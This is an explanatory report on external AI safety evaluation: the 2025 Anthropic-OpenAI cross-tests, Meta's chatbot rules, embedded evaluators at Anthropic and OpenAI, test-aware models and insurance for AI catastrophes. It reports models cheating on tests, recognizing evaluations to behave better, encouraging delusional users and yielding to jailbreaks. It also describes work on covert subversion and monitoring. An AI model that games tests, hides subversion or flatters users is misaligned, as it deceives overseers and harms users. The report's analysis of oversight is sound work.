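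*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. The researchers had a version of Claude play the user in thousands of simulated conversations, many long and strange, and had Claude score the results. They found no egregiously misaligned model from either company. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, behaved as well as Anthropic's best models or better on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, usually when the simulated user did nothing more than ask.

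Every model sometimes encouraged users who seemed delusional, especially GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. A model typically pushed back at first and suggested getting help, then gave in after a few more turns. A customer who tried the model for ten minutes could easily have missed this.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at obeying their standing instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. On questions that test whether a model makes up facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, and were often wrong when they did answer.

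The exercise depended on cooperation. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the other could test them properly, and the two companies exchanged results before publishing to avoid major misunderstandings. Anthropic's team could not use tests that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. It also ran most of its tests in software built for Claude, where GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. Bowman and colleagues blamed their own software for most of these errors, but a hostile rival could have presented them as faults in OpenAI's models.

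A rival can also mislead buyers with accurate results. Suppose two rivals' models are equally safe, and one rival runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of making its own model look clearly better by luck. That rival has a 64% chance of getting at least one such result, and can advertise it without mentioning the others.

Rivals gain little by exposing a fault they share. Anthropic could hardly have won customers by announcing that GPT-4.1 encouraged delusions when Claude Opus 4 did the same. A developer can also cut off a rival's access to its models. Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools that same August, after OpenAI's programmers allegedly broke its terms by using Claude while building new models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

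Buyers could do little with the results by the time they came out. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, which advised business customers, noted that the tests did not cover it. OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic and better at resisting misuse, and Anthropic reported similar progress with Claude Opus 4.1. But OpenAI also said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities, so it might have made the same improvements without the exercise.

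Bowman and colleagues expect joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because the exercises take so much organizing. They would rather publish their tests for anyone to use. Outsiders could then test a model without its developer's cooperation, though developers could also train their models to do well on the published tests.

### Reuters and Meta's chatbot rules

Journalists rarely have access to a developer's systems, but they can obtain its documents. In August 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described more than 200 pages of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children.

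The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. A company can call such behavior a malfunction, but a written rule is much harder to explain that way. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

Meta removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them, before Reuters published and without customers having to act. But Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta had no comment on a rule that let a chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It also would not share the updated document, so outsiders could not check how much it had corrected.

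About two weeks after Reuters published its report, Meta said it was also training its chatbots not to flirt with minors or discuss suicide with them. By then, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation and members of both parties had expressed alarm, according to *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report* (Singh, 2025). Meta also stopped minors from using some of its chatbot characters, such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl," according to The Decoder. In October it previewed controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until it had built a new version, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026).

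Lost sales probably do not explain these changes. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertisers, and the teenagers were not paying for the chatbots. Meta had much more to fear from Congress and the public.

The story was also easier to report than most hidden faults, because there was a written rule to quote and readers needed no training to see what was wrong with it. A reporter who learned that a model sabotages one program in ten million would have no such document and would have to persuade an editor that the number mattered.

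### What evaluators could publish

Independent evaluators can look for undocumented faults, and they have no competing model to sell. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI lists several evaluators that tested o3 before its release, including METR, Apollo Research and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model as well as final launch candidates.

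TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had relatively little time to test o3, though OpenAI denied compromising on safety. METR still found, and published, that the model tended to manipulate tests in its own favor. OpenAI had not eliminated the problem more than a year after releasing o3, when METR caught another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating on tests.

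Cases like this may make evaluators look less effective than they are. If a tester finds a fault before launch and the developer fixes it, customers and the public may never hear about it.

Evaluators have often needed a developer's permission to publish what they learn. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

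### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but that evaluators could see this information and publish their conclusions about it.

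Negotiations over those conclusions were difficult. Both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company computers and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees could not access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16.

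| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can request redactions and chooses which staff Apollo may freely talk to |
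| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and reward hacking | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

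Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But if an employee tells Apollo, for example, that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines and Apollo cannot establish it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the employee said.

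Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the evaluators would investigate. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and the work they would do, but thought the program fell short of Altman's promise.

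Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it for the work. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz noted that Goodfire, an evaluator at OpenAI, had reportedly turned down an acquisition worth more than $5 billion. The refusal is evidence of independence, but other evaluators might be less independent if they hoped for a similar offer.

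Employees may also be afraid to tell evaluators about problems. OpenAI fired three people that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right, the firings may make other employees hesitate to speak to evaluators.

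OpenAI had no legal obligation to let the evaluators in, but it was under political pressure. The company said the program supported its commitments under the voluntary White House safety agreement. California sued OpenAI the same week, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general described as a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo planned to work at OpenAI for four months, so buyers would not see its full findings until 2027.

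### Models that recognize tests

Even an evaluator with good access can miss a fault if the model recognizes the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 1% of tests. If its successor still misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognizes 98% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. A buyer who compares the published rates will conclude that the new model is ten times as safe.

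In one of OpenAI's tests in the 2025 exercise, Claude Sonnet 4 suspected that its instructions might be role-play or an attempt to manipulate it, and obeyed neither those instructions nor the simulated attacker. Artificial tests can also exaggerate risk. Bowman and colleagues cautioned that their strange scenarios might have provoked misbehavior that would be unlikely in real use.

Embedded evaluators can partly avoid this problem by reading records of real work. Among the claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI are that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Both claims matter because a clean record is weak evidence if a model can plan subversion without leaving a trace.

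Evaluators could also have every record a developer holds and still be unable to find the few that matter, because there may be far more than people can read. The three researchers from METR and Redwood Research who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

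### Whether buyers act on safety findings

Published findings can change what people buy only if they help buyers choose between the options they have. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies on safety and asks them about their practices. The grades may help investors or legislators, but each one covers a whole company, and a business choosing between two models needs to know which is more likely to go wrong in its own work.

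OpenAI's revenue kept growing after METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but the company also cut prices and had a new model, so the growth is weak evidence about whether buyers cared.

An experiment would give a better answer. A service that sells access to several developers' models could show safety ratings to a random half of its business customers and compare what the two halves buy. It could also vary prices to find out how much more customers will pay for a better rating. A survey that only asks people whether they value safety would be much less useful, because they can say yes without paying more for it.

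Even buyers who read and believe a rating may have good financial reasons to ignore it. Suppose a safer model costs a company $10,000 more a year and cuts its yearly chance of a serious failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A failure would cost the company $2 million and other people $50 million. The safer model would reduce the company's own losses by an average of only $1,000 a year, so the company buys the other one. The average reduction in total losses, including other people's, would be $26,000 a year. Better information about the model would not change the company's choice, but making the company pay for the harm to others would.

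### Insurance against AI disasters

Insurers that would have to pay for a disaster have a reason to look for its causes, whether or not customers care about them.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examined when insurance makes companies more careful. Insurance also makes them less careful because somebody else pays for their accidents, which is called moral hazard. Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh moral hazard. To reduce losses, insurers can charge careless clients more, make clients bear part of each loss, monitor them, refuse to cover them, or pay for safety research.

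Suppose a developer has $2 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. Spending $30 million a year on a precaution would halve that chance, preventing $50 million of expected harm annually. But the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected losses by only $10 million a year, and it doesn't take the precaution. If the law requires the developer to buy full cover, and the insurer charges $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it, the developer will take it. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has taken the precaution and charges $100 million either way, the developer won't take it.

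Trout expects insurance to help least with small risks and accidents that hurt a company's own customers, because market forces already give companies a reason to prevent those. It could help more with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He argues that AI developers may take too little care with such risks because they are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and rivals can benefit from safety research without paying for it. A disaster at one company would also damage the whole industry's reputation.

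Critics of this approach can point to many cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to comply only on paper or hide information to avoid liability. Trout accepts that insurers sometimes do this, and his proposals try to prevent it. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, though he states that it did not fund the research.

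Insurers can price small, frequent losses fairly easily. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a passenger, for example, the claim cost a few hundred dollars, and an insurer can count how often such claims occur. Catastrophic risks are much harder to cover, and standard policies typically exclude them.

An insurer that covers 10,000 houses, each with an independent 1% chance of burning down in a year, can expect roughly 80 to 120 fires and set its prices accordingly. If it instead covers three AI developers, each with a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster in a year, its expected losses are $3 billion a year. But in about 97 years out of 100 it pays nothing, and in the others it owes at least $100 billion. It has to keep that much money available, and if this costs 5% a year, the developers must pay $5 billion a year on top of the $3 billion. The 1% is also a guess, because insurers have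 no records of AI catastrophes to calculate it from. If the true chance is 3%, the expected losses are $9 billion a year, which is more than the $8 billion in premiums.

Trout doubts that suitable cover will appear by itself, so he proposes a law requiring it, only for major developers and only for catastrophic risks. Ideally, a single specialized insurer would cover them all, so it would not be tempted to underprice risks to win clients from a competitor. He would prefer a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If one developer caused a disaster, the others would share the cost, so each would have a reason to check how careful its rivals are. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a "pure captive," an insurer that the developer owns and that covers no one else, because no outsider would have money at risk.

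He also thinks insurance would work best if the law made developers liable for a catastrophe even if they had not been careless, or made them the only party liable. Victims would then have less to prove, and the insurer would know more clearly whose losses it had to cover.

The insurer would still have to find out how dangerous each model is. It would need much of the access that METR and Apollo had to negotiate for, though it could refuse to cover developers that withheld that access. If it based premiums on test results, a developer could get a discount because its model had become better at recognizing tests, even if the model was no safer.
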